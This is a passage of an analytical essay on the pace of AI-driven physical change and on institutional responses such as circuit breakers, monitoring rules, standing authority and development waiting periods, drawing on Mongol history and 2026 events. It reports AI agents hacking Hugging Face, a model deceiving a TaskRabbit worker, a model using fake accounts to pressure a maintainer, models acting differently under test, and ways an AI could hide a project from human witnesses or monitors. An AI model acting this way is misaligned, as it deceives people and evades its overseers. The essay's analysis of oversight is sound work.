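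Simulation also doesn't help when the goal is a physical object. An AI trying to acquire ten thousand drones can design them in an afternoon, but it still has to get them built. It might do better to change the goal and take control of existing drones. This is the most worrying kind of redesign because it replaces a slow industrial project with a fast digital one. It also makes the security of existing machines more important than how fast new ones can be built.

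So the reply works well for software and some research, but poorly for anything that needs a lot of new equipment. How poorly depends on how fast the stock of equipment can grow.

### How fast industry could double

In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Damon Binder discussed how fast an economy could grow if it copied itself and labour were free. Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. He can use these to estimate how much steel, machinery and electricity it takes to build another steelworks, machine shop and power station. He finds that all the industries together could produce a full set of their own equipment, and so double, in roughly a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.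 He also thinks scarce raw materials would not be a hard barrier.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for much faster growth, with a doubling every week, and the limits that natural resources would set. They describe three phases of expansion, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without them, and eventually machines build things with atomic precision.

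Governments would have far more time to respond if industry doubled every year than if it doubled every week. Industry would grow about a thousandfold in ten years at the annual rate, and in ten weeks at the weekly rate. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, it would grow 32-fold in the five years between the proposal of the EU's AI Act and the original date for its high-risk duties. Legislators would see that enormous change coming and could pass several laws along the way. Weekly doubling would leave them almost no time to act. It also couldn't last, because a year of it would multiply industry by more than four million billion, and the planet would run out of nearly every resource long before that.

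Binder's estimate assumes that labour is free, meaning that machines can already do all the digging, wiring, repairing and driving that people do now. It therefore describes how fast the expansion would go once it was under way, but not how long it would take to develop those machines. A regulator who accepts his figure could still have decades to prepare, or very little time, depending on how soon robots can do this work.

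Factories and mines are also hard to hide. An expansion on this scale would presumably need the consent of the companies and governments whose land it covered. Binder thinks competition would make restraint hard to sustain, because a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. If so, people might see and approve every stage of the expansion, which is a different danger from that of an agent acting before anyone notices.

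### Robots in late 2026

Robots are not yet close to doing all of that work. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number of industrial robots in use rose 9% in 2025, to five million. At that rate, the number doubles about every eight years:

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.09 ≈ 8

Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, but the total grew by only about 400,000. The rest presumably replaced worn-out machines, and a self-copying industry would have to replace its machines too. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China installed 354,000 of them, 20% more than the year before. The federation expects only moderate growth in the Chinese market, averaging 5% to 10% a year through 2029.

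Most industrial robots do a narrow job in a fixed place. Humanoid robots are closer to what Binder's assumption requires, and their numbers are rising much faster. Counterpoint Research found that shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly 300% higher than a year earlier, which means they doubled about every six months. The largest maker, AGIBOT, shipped around 9,700 in those six months.

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. Counterpoint counted over 22,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026, while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body who put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000. Estimates for 2025 range from more than 13,000 (Omdia, cited in Fortune, 2026) to more than 18,000 (IDC, 2026). The firms may define a humanoid differently.

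Their uses matter more than the exact count. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026. Entertainment, education and data collection took over 60% of the robots, and guiding visitors and shoppers about 19%. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%:

22,000 × 18% ≈ 4,000 robots for factories and warehouses

Factories install more than 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same period. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a different count, in which industrial and commercial uses make up over 70%, but "commercial" could easily include robots hired to perform at events such as shop openings.

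Companies are now buying robots partly to record the unwritten physical know-how that Hossenfelder expected AI to lack. The shortage of such data may shrink as the number of robots grows, but this doesn't refute her, since nobody knows how much data is enough.

IDC forecasts more than 510,000 humanoid robot shipments in 2030, about 28 times its figure for 2025. That is roughly one doubling a year. The rate happens to match Binder's, but it applies to a single product that started from almost nothing, and human workers will make most of the parts. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, or about 700 for every industrial robot, so for some years an AI will mostly need people to build things for it.

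### How the Mongols borrowed engineers

The Mongols had a similar problem with walls. A fast army has to stop when it reaches a fortified city, and how long the campaign takes then depends on the siege. In a hypothetical campaign with a 30-day ride followed by a 300-day siege, horses twice as fast would save 15 days, while engineers who could halve the siege would save 150.

The Mongols did not learn siege work on the steppe. In 1209 Genghis Khan's army tried to flood the capital of the Tanguts, in what is now north-west China, by diverting a river, but the water flooded the Mongols' own camp. They solved the problem by taking engineers from the peoples they conquered. When Hülegü marched west in the 1250s, he brought a thousand households of Chinese artillerymen, according to the Persian chronicler Juvayni. The engineers and their ox-wagons helped slow the march, but Hülegü accepted this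 delay to make his sieges faster. Once his army had surrounded Baghdad in early 1258, the city fell within two weeks.

Expertise from abroad could take the Mongols a long time to obtain. They besieged the Chinese city of Xiangyang from 1268, and after several years without success Kublai Khan asked his nephew in Iran for help. The siege had lasted about four years by the time two Muslim engineers arrived and built a type of heavy catapult that the defenders had not faced before. The engineers then ended the siege fairly quickly. Xiangyang's twin city fell early in 1273, and Xiangyang surrendered soon after.

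### Human hands for AI

An AI could also use people's skills, as the Mongols used those of captured engineers, although this comparison is an inference. It can't hold anyone prisoner, so it would have to pay people, persuade them, or rely on work they already do in their jobs. The evidence for these three routes is very uneven.

In the best-known case of an AI paying someone, researchers from the group that became METR tested an early version of GPT-4 in 2023. The model needed a person to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. The model answered that it had a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers had helped the model, so it wasn't acting alone, but the test showed that a stranger may do a job for a model without knowing it. People also had to restock the shelves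 for Claude in Anthropic's office shop, though they all knew they were working for an AI.

Each of these jobs took a few minutes. No public case appears to show an agent secretly hiring people and managing them through a long physical project. An agent with stolen money could probably order custom parts online without meeting anyone, since suppliers mostly care about getting paid. Getting a dozen contractors to assemble, test and repair something unfamiliar would be much harder.

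The evidence on persuasion is mainly about what models will try, such as Claude Mythos 5's use of fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer in the AISI test. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become much better than people at persuasion. Cortés's allies already had good reasons to hate the Aztecs, and an AI might also do best by looking for people whose goals roughly match its own, since they would need less persuading than people who disagree.

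Ordinary employment is by far the strongest route because it is already working. Some of the money Anthropic spends every day ends up with people who make chips, lay cables and build data centres. They work for wages, so no model has to convince them of anything. Davidson and MacAskill's first phase, in which AI directs human labour, would extend this arrangement. If a company let a model run its purchasing, the model could have things built by placing orders, and a harmful order might look much like the others.

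Human hands still work at human speed. An electrician takes as long to wire a room for an AI as for anyone else, so hiring people gives an AI access to the physical steps without making them much faster. More workers can help when the job divides neatly, but every worker is also a possible witness. Suppose each has a 1% chance of noticing something odd and reporting it, independently of the rest:

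1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Somebody will probably report a project that has a hundred workers, but the chance is under 10% if it has only ten. An AI could lower the odds by giving each worker a small, innocent-looking part, and OpenAI's alerts of June and July 2026 show that a warning can reach the right company without stopping anything. Still, a secret plan that needs many workers is much easier to discover than one that needs none.

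### When the defender has the slow steps

Slow physical steps hinder defenders as well. For example, in December 2026 two AI companies disclosed flaws in widely used systems that take months or years to replace.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check that a website or software update is genuine. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government before making the announcement. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods, and they say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public.

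British officials had already confirmed part of this. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and valid and said it affected algorithms in current use. The US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The two companies say the new weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards.

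Replacing cryptography is slow because it is built into many layers of computer systems. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, explains that engineers have to revise the rules computers use to communicate, then shared software libraries, the systems that issue digital certificates, and finally applications. Manufacturers must also upgrade or redesign hardware that contains cryptography, partly because the new keys are often larger. Going from a standard to full use has historically taken 10 to 20 years.

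Amdahl's law applies here too. A power company might need 24 months to replace its old cryptography, with six spent finding it and rewriting software and 18 spent replacing equipment at hundreds of sites. An AI that did the search and software work 100 times faster would cut the total only to about 18 months. The National Security Agency's advice included identifying equipment that nobody can patch (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

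But not all of the delay is physical. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own move several years from now but have brought it forward to the first half of 2027. Evidently much of the original schedule reflected priorities, and urgency could shorten it. Both companies are rich and run mostly on modern software, so a water utility with 20-year-old controllers shouldn't expect to do the same.

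Official deadlines are later. Otto reports that a US executive order earlier in the year had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and that Google was aiming for 2029. The NCSC told organisations to act urgently, but in line with its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030.

Defenders were lucky that worry about quantum computers had started the move to post-quantum cryptography years before AI models became good at breaking codes. About 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse. In July 2026, after earlier AI results in the field, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could hardly be a better time for such an ability to appear, provided AI doesn't undermine the new methods as well (quoted in Willison 2026). On 30 November Anthropic published separate research that slightly weakened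 the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Otto reports that the research is no practical threat but left the company somewhat less confident in those standards over the long run. If one of them eventually failed, defenders would have to repeat the slow replacement.

An attacker has fewer slow steps than a defender. Once someone knows how to break an algorithm, reading intercepted messages requires computing power, but not building a factory or visiting hundreds of sites. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and wait until they can break the encryption. A message sent in December 2030 with the old encryption, and meant to stay secret for ten years, is safe only if nobody can break that encryption before the end of 2040. Upgrading the system in 2031 would not protect copies already stored.

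The attack may still take a state's resources, since Whitehouse expects it to remain a matter for national security and beyond the reach of criminals. Outsiders can't check what it takes while the methods are secret. The secrecy gives defenders time only until someone else makes the same discovery, and the companies point out that labs outside America are also doing research. If another lab found the weaknesses in December 2027, a system that met the British deadline on its last day would have been exposed for three years.

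## How slower institutions adapt

Hungary and Egypt both survived the Mongols, but only Egypt did so by acting quickly. Egypt had two and a half years between the fall of Baghdad in 1258 and its first battle with a Mongol army, while Hungary had 43 years between the Mongols' withdrawal in 1242 and their next full invasion.

### Hungary's castles

In 1241 most Hungarian forts were earth and timber, and the Mongols took them easily. Stone walls did better, and the citadel at Esztergom and the fortified abbey of Pannonhalma both held out. King Béla had been taking land back from his nobles before the invasion, but this experience led him to grant land to lords who would build castles. By his death in 1270 the country had nearly a hundred new castles, or three to four a year. He also invited the Cumans back and married his heir to one of them.

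A castle lets people bring themselves and their grain behind a wall within hours, and the invader then has to choose between a siege and riding past. It doesn't make a levy assemble sooner, so the Mongols could still make several moves before the king's army appeared, but fewer of those moves would do damage that Hungary couldn't repair.

The castles were tested in the winter of 1285, when the princes Talabuga and Nogai invaded from the western steppe. They reached Pest but apparently took no major castle, and they left within months after heavy losses. Historians disagree about how much the castles contributed to this outcome, how large the army was, and whether it came to conquer or to plunder. The Galician–Volhynian Chronicle, from a neighbouring principality, attributes the losses to Talabuga's men getting lost and starving in the Carpathians. Both explanations could be partly right,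 since an army that couldn't reach the grain behind the castle walls would already have been short of food when it got to the mountains.

The castles also weakened the crown, because lords could use them to hold out against the king as well as the Mongols. By 1300 a handful of magnates ruled much of Hungary, and the crown did not subdue them until the early 1320s.

### The Mamluks

Egypt's rulers, the Mamluks, were soldiers whom earlier sultans had bought as slaves. Many came from the same steppe peoples as the Cumans. They were a standing army of mounted archers, so they didn't have to wait for troops to assemble. Hülegü took Aleppo in January 1260, and his forces entered Damascus in March. Sultan Qutuz left Egypt in late July and defeated the Mongols at Ayn Jalut, in Palestine, on 3 September.

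Hülegü wasn't at Ayn Jalut. He had taken most of his army out of Syria that spring and left a general, Kitbuqa, with perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 men. Many historians connect the withdrawal with the death of the Great Khan Möngke. In a letter to the king of France two years later, Hülegü blamed a lack of food and fodder, and Smith, who calculated his marching speeds, argues that Syria couldn't feed enough ponies for a large Mongol army to stay. Nobody is sure which side had more men in the battle, but the army the Mamluks beat was a small part of the one that had taken Baghdad.

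Most of the adaptation came after the victory. Baybars, who seized the throne that autumn, set up a relay post that brought news from Damascus to Cairo in about four days. Its couriers covered the roughly 700 km at about 175 km a day, around half the speed of Ghazan's couriers forty years later. Historians disagree about how much he copied the yam and how much he revived the post of earlier caliphs. Beacons and carrier pigeons gave faster warning from the frontier on the Euphrates. The Mamluks also sent men to burn the grass along the invasion routes to deprive the Mongols of supplies.

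None of this made Syria safe. Ghazan defeated the Mamluks in 1299 and held Damascus for a few months before he too withdrew, and the two sides made peace only in the 1320s. But the Mamluks had reduced the Mongols' speed advantage by learning of attacks sooner, keeping troops ready to meet them, and slowing the enemy down.

Modern institutions have similar choices. They can let a machine act automatically, help people decide faster, or slow the other side down.

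### Acting automatically

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the Flash Crash. The two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in a joint report that September. At 2:32 pm an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price.

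High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This reselling raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although there were hardly any real buyers.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Five seconds is too short for an official to pick up a telephone, but a program that reacts in a thousandth of a second could have taken 5,000 steps in that time. The pause interrupted the loop long enough for buyers to return.

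One recovery can't prove that the pause caused it, but individual shares, which had no such pause, kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes, some at one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from the shares' most recent normal prices.

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts activity automatically when a set threshold is crossed. The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, but the fall on 6 May 2010 never reached their 10% threshold. Within weeks, by June, regulators had added a five-minute pause for any of several hundred large shares that moved 10% within five minutes. The full repair took about three years. By 2013 regulators had replaced the pauses with moving price limits and lowered the first market-wide threshold to 7%. The market-wide breakers halted trading four times in March 2020,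 as the pandemic spread.

Circuit breakers can also make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Investors who expected a halt rushed to sell before it, which helped trigger it. On the fourth trading day the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities dropped the rule that night. In New York on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses made it hard to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

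Traders can also exploit automatic systems. US prosecutors later charged a trader working from his parents' house near London with helping to cause the Flash Crash. They said he placed huge orders that he meant to cancel, so that other firms' programs would react to them. He pleaded guilty to this kind of deception, though economists doubt that his orders mattered much that day.

AI companies have begun to set rules for their own agents that work something like circuit breakers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rules the company adopted after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and the staff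 on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work.

60 minutes × 60 seconds ÷ 22 seconds per action ≈ 164 actions

At the average pace of the July attack, the agents could take about 164 actions in that hour, or about 330 at the pace of the busiest day. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the attack. The rule also reverses the default, so the on-call staff, who saw no reason to stop the evaluation in June, now need a reason to let one continue. A person still has to carry out the pause, which makes this slower and less certain than what the Chicago exchange did, and it works only if the detectors pick something up.

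OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. False alarms also cause delays. Suppose a company checks 100,000 agent runs a day, ten of them dangerous. If its monitor catches nine of those ten and flags one in a thousand harmless runs, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day and nine real ones. Hardly anyone will notice if each false alarm pauses one run for half an hour, but if each one stops the whole company for that long, one after another, the pauses will add up to 50 hours a day.

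Automatic rules suit actions that are narrow and easy to reverse. After an automatic trading halt, an exchange can reopen and cancel bad trades. Automated air defence is harder to justify by this standard because nobody can recall a missile after launch. Armies accept it mainly because they would otherwise be hit.

### Deciding faster

Many decisions are too complicated to settle with a threshold, so people have to make them, preferably soon. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The comparison is slightly more hopeful than it sounds, because in the novel the trees confer for three days and then act in time.

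The economists Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann think financial supervisors could use AI to shorten their deliberations. In a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, they argue that AI will make financial crises unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. Banks' systems monitor one another's trades, and when one reacts to a sign of trouble, the others may treat the reaction as confirmation. Many banks also buy their systems from the same few suppliers, so the systems are likely to reach the same conclusion at about the same time.

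Danielsson and Uthemann want supervisors to run AI inside the divisions that oversee banks rather than leave it to the IT department. A direct link between the supervisor's system and each bank's would let the supervisor ask how the bank's AI would respond to a shock, instead of waiting for periodic reports. Countries that can't share confidential data could each train a model on their own data and share only the weights. They also suggest facilities that release cash automatically in a crisis, because committee meetings will probably be too slow.

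If a bank run takes 40 minutes and a committee needs three hours to approve a loan, the loan arrives after the bank has failed. An automatic facility could lend within a minute. But banks would soon learn what triggers it, and a bank that can count on the money has less reason to keep enough cash of its own. Danielsson and Uthemann describe AI as very good at finding gaps in regulations, and a fixed lending formula would be an attractive target.

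The direct link also has a weakness, because it measures how a bank's AI answers a hypothetical question, and some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. If the supervisor buys its model from the same supplier as the banks, its model may also make the same mistakes as theirs. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to track which suppliers the banks use, but they doubt that most authorities could afford to build their own models.

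Supervisors could also shorten the first part of the response by working on site at AI companies. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposes borrowing "resident examiners" from banking, where teams of regulators work inside the largest banks. Like Klonick, she worries that the rules overlook models used only inside a company. As a first step, she suggests running the existing pre-release tests on each company's best internal models, perhaps once a quarter.

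A quarterly test would find dangerous abilities about 45 days after they appeared, on average. An examiner in the building might hear about an alert the same day, but OpenAI's own staff knew about their alert in June and continued the work. Having an examiner on site helps only if the examiner can interpret the alert and has the power to stop the work.

That power is *standing authority*, which officials hold in advance and can use without a new law, a court case or a long deliberation. California had it over Waymo, which is why the freeway order took days. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, collects several proposals to create it for AI:

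- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would make the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models.
- An expert report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, would have companies prove that the switch works and let the state order a dangerous model shut down.
- Senator Mark Kelly would give technical and security agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each, much as biological laboratories have safety levels.

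Karen Kornbluh offers a useful example from hazardous-waste law. Congress set deadlines for the regulator and wrote strict rules that would take effect automatically if the regulator missed them. This approach gives companies a reason to want the regulator to finish on time, when those that benefit from having no rules would otherwise gain from every month of delay.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The federal centre that tests AI models, which would do much of the work, has about $10 million a year by Kornbluh's figures, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. Some people doubt that new powers are needed. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks existing cybersecurity laws are probably sufficient. His opinion carries some weight because the agents attacked his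 company, but those laws mainly punish break-ins after they happen.

### Slowing the faster side

Limiting how quickly companies build stronger models would be the closest thing to burning the Mongols' pasture. It would give institutions longer to prepare for the next agent, though it wouldn't slow one that is already running. The extra time matters most if AI models begin to build their own successors.

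Support for such a limit grew quickly inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives most of the credit for the letter to two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, though it also mentions a conspiracy theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind it.

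Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and the heads of several rival companies backed the idea. Three days later, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump and Congress were in no hurry. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. By early December there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

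In a more detailed proposal on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on AI improving AI, and government power over the pace of the whole frontier. The limit on AI improving AI would be a waiting period. A company that trained a significantly more capable model couldn't use it to help build later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait.

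This sets a minimum cycle time. If each model builds the next, only so many generations can be built in a year, however fast the research becomes. The table shows that maximum and the total waiting time over six generations.

| Waiting period | Most links in a year | Total wait over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 360 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 540 days |

In a year and a half, an official with standing authority can act many times, but US agencies took four years on average to write the rules that the Government Accountability Office examined. The wait would also gain less time than the table suggests as long as people still do much of the research. If a new model only doubles the speed of research, the company can still do half as much work with the older model during the wait, so waiting 90 days sets it back by about 45 days.

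That caveat may not last. Kornbluh cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI does more of the work. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a project on an open problem in AI safety, in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar amount of time.

Companies could game the waiting period, depending on what counts as "significantly" more capable. If the threshold were a 10% improvement on some index, a company could train two models in succession, each 6% better than the last, and gain more than 12% without waiting. The forbidden research would also be hard to define. Amodei himself describes a spectrum that runs from making chip calculations more efficient, which AI has helped with for years, to a model that builds its successor without human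 involvement. An outsider can see a data centre being built but not what the model inside is working on, so enforcing the wait would rely heavily on the resident evaluators.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of assessments and audits, but the makers of many small custom models cannot. His argument has some merit, since compliance costs of $20 million would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue but would put most startups out of business.

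The charge fits the waiting period less well, because that rule would apply only to models that advance the frontier. It would bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not a startup with a small custom model, and if anything it would help followers catch up. Congress could also exempt small developers from the audits, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, since anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

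Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström compares him to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 85. Häggström wants the companies to stop, on their own if necessary. The 84 days in the table are his own calculation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sides with Häggström in that debate, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he strongly agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying them shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

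Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further than Amodei. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 but not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. That month Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress. A ban avoids the argument about whether 60 days is enough, but officials would have just as much trouble deciding which research it covers.

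### What the companies did themselves

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. When the company announced the measures on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, after concluding that isolated test environments alone could not contain very capable models.

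Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic has also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and has adopted its own 14-day waiting period, which Häggström considers inadequate.

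Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. That is probably true for the company, because a firm with a three-month lead gives up half of it by waiting six weeks. But six weeks would have been of little use to a regulator who had to start by drafting a rule. This mismatch is the best argument for a law that binds every company at once, because then no company loses its lead by waiting.

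A company can also lift the limits it sets voluntarily. Anthropic has proposed a global mechanism for slowing down, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control. It accepts that this would require the leading labs to take part and some credible way to prove that they had slowed. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the proposal was sincere and thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed. The later delay is some evidence against his view, though a company preparing a stronger model might have wanted six more weeks of security work anyway.

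### Who holds the switch

Every one of these remedies gives somebody more power, as Béla's castles did. An official who can shut down a dangerous model can also shut down a political opponent's model, or threaten to. This worry is plausible, since in 2026 the US government both forced Anthropic to withdraw models from public use and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court now lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, so an agency with the power to shut down models would answer to the White House more directly than it once might have.

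Leaving the switch with the companies is hardly better. Their managers would lose money by using it, and a company that alone decided when its strongest AI systems ran would have great power over everyone who depended on them.

Speed and accountability conflict less if the emergency power is narrow and expires automatically. For example, a law could let an official suspend one model for 14 days and require a judge's approval to extend the suspension. Without that approval, a mistaken or malicious order would do harm for only two weeks. Hungary's kings, by contrast, gave away land permanently, and it took a war to regain control of it.

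### Surviving the first blow

Hungary could build castles after 1242 because it had survived its defeat by the Mongols, which was very lucky. Estimates of how many of its people died range from about 15% to half. Béla escaped to the Adriatic coast, and the Mongols left for reasons that historians still debate. Khwarezm and the caliphate in Baghdad did not survive to adapt, so a list of states that learned from a Mongol invasion leaves out those that were destroyed. Markets recovered much more easily in 2010, when prices rebounded within the hour and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades.

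People who expect one decisive strike from AI think humanity would be in Baghdad's position, with no chance to adapt after the attack. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, expect a superintelligent AI to hide its intentions until it can win. In Häggström's analogy, a driver who goes over the edge cannot learn from the mistake. If they are right, only precautions taken in advance will help, and most institutional learning will come too late.

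The Mamluks are a partial answer because they learned from what had happened to others, having seen Baghdad and Aleppo fall before they fought the Mongols. AI has already caused survivable incidents that can serve as similar warnings. The July break-in harmed a few companies and led OpenAI to adopt the 30-minute rule, which firms that the agents did not break into could also adopt.

Some invented numbers show how much this kind of learning could achieve. Suppose there will be ten serious AI incidents, and the first has a 10% chance of being one that humanity can't recover from. If nobody learns anything, each of the others has the same chance:

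1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If defenders halve the chance after every incident they survive, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total risk falls to about 19%, so learning removes most of the danger. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the first incident, which learning from later ones cannot reduce. If each generation of models is also twice as dangerous as the last, the halving only cancels the increase, and the total risk returns to 65%.

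How well slower institutions adapt depends a good deal on whether later failures resemble early ones. Hungary's castles still worked in 1285 because the returning Mongols fought much as their grandfathers had. Companies that prepare for another attack as noisy as the one in July 2026 may not be ready for a quieter one. At the present rate, they will have months between generations of models, while Hungary had decades between invasions.
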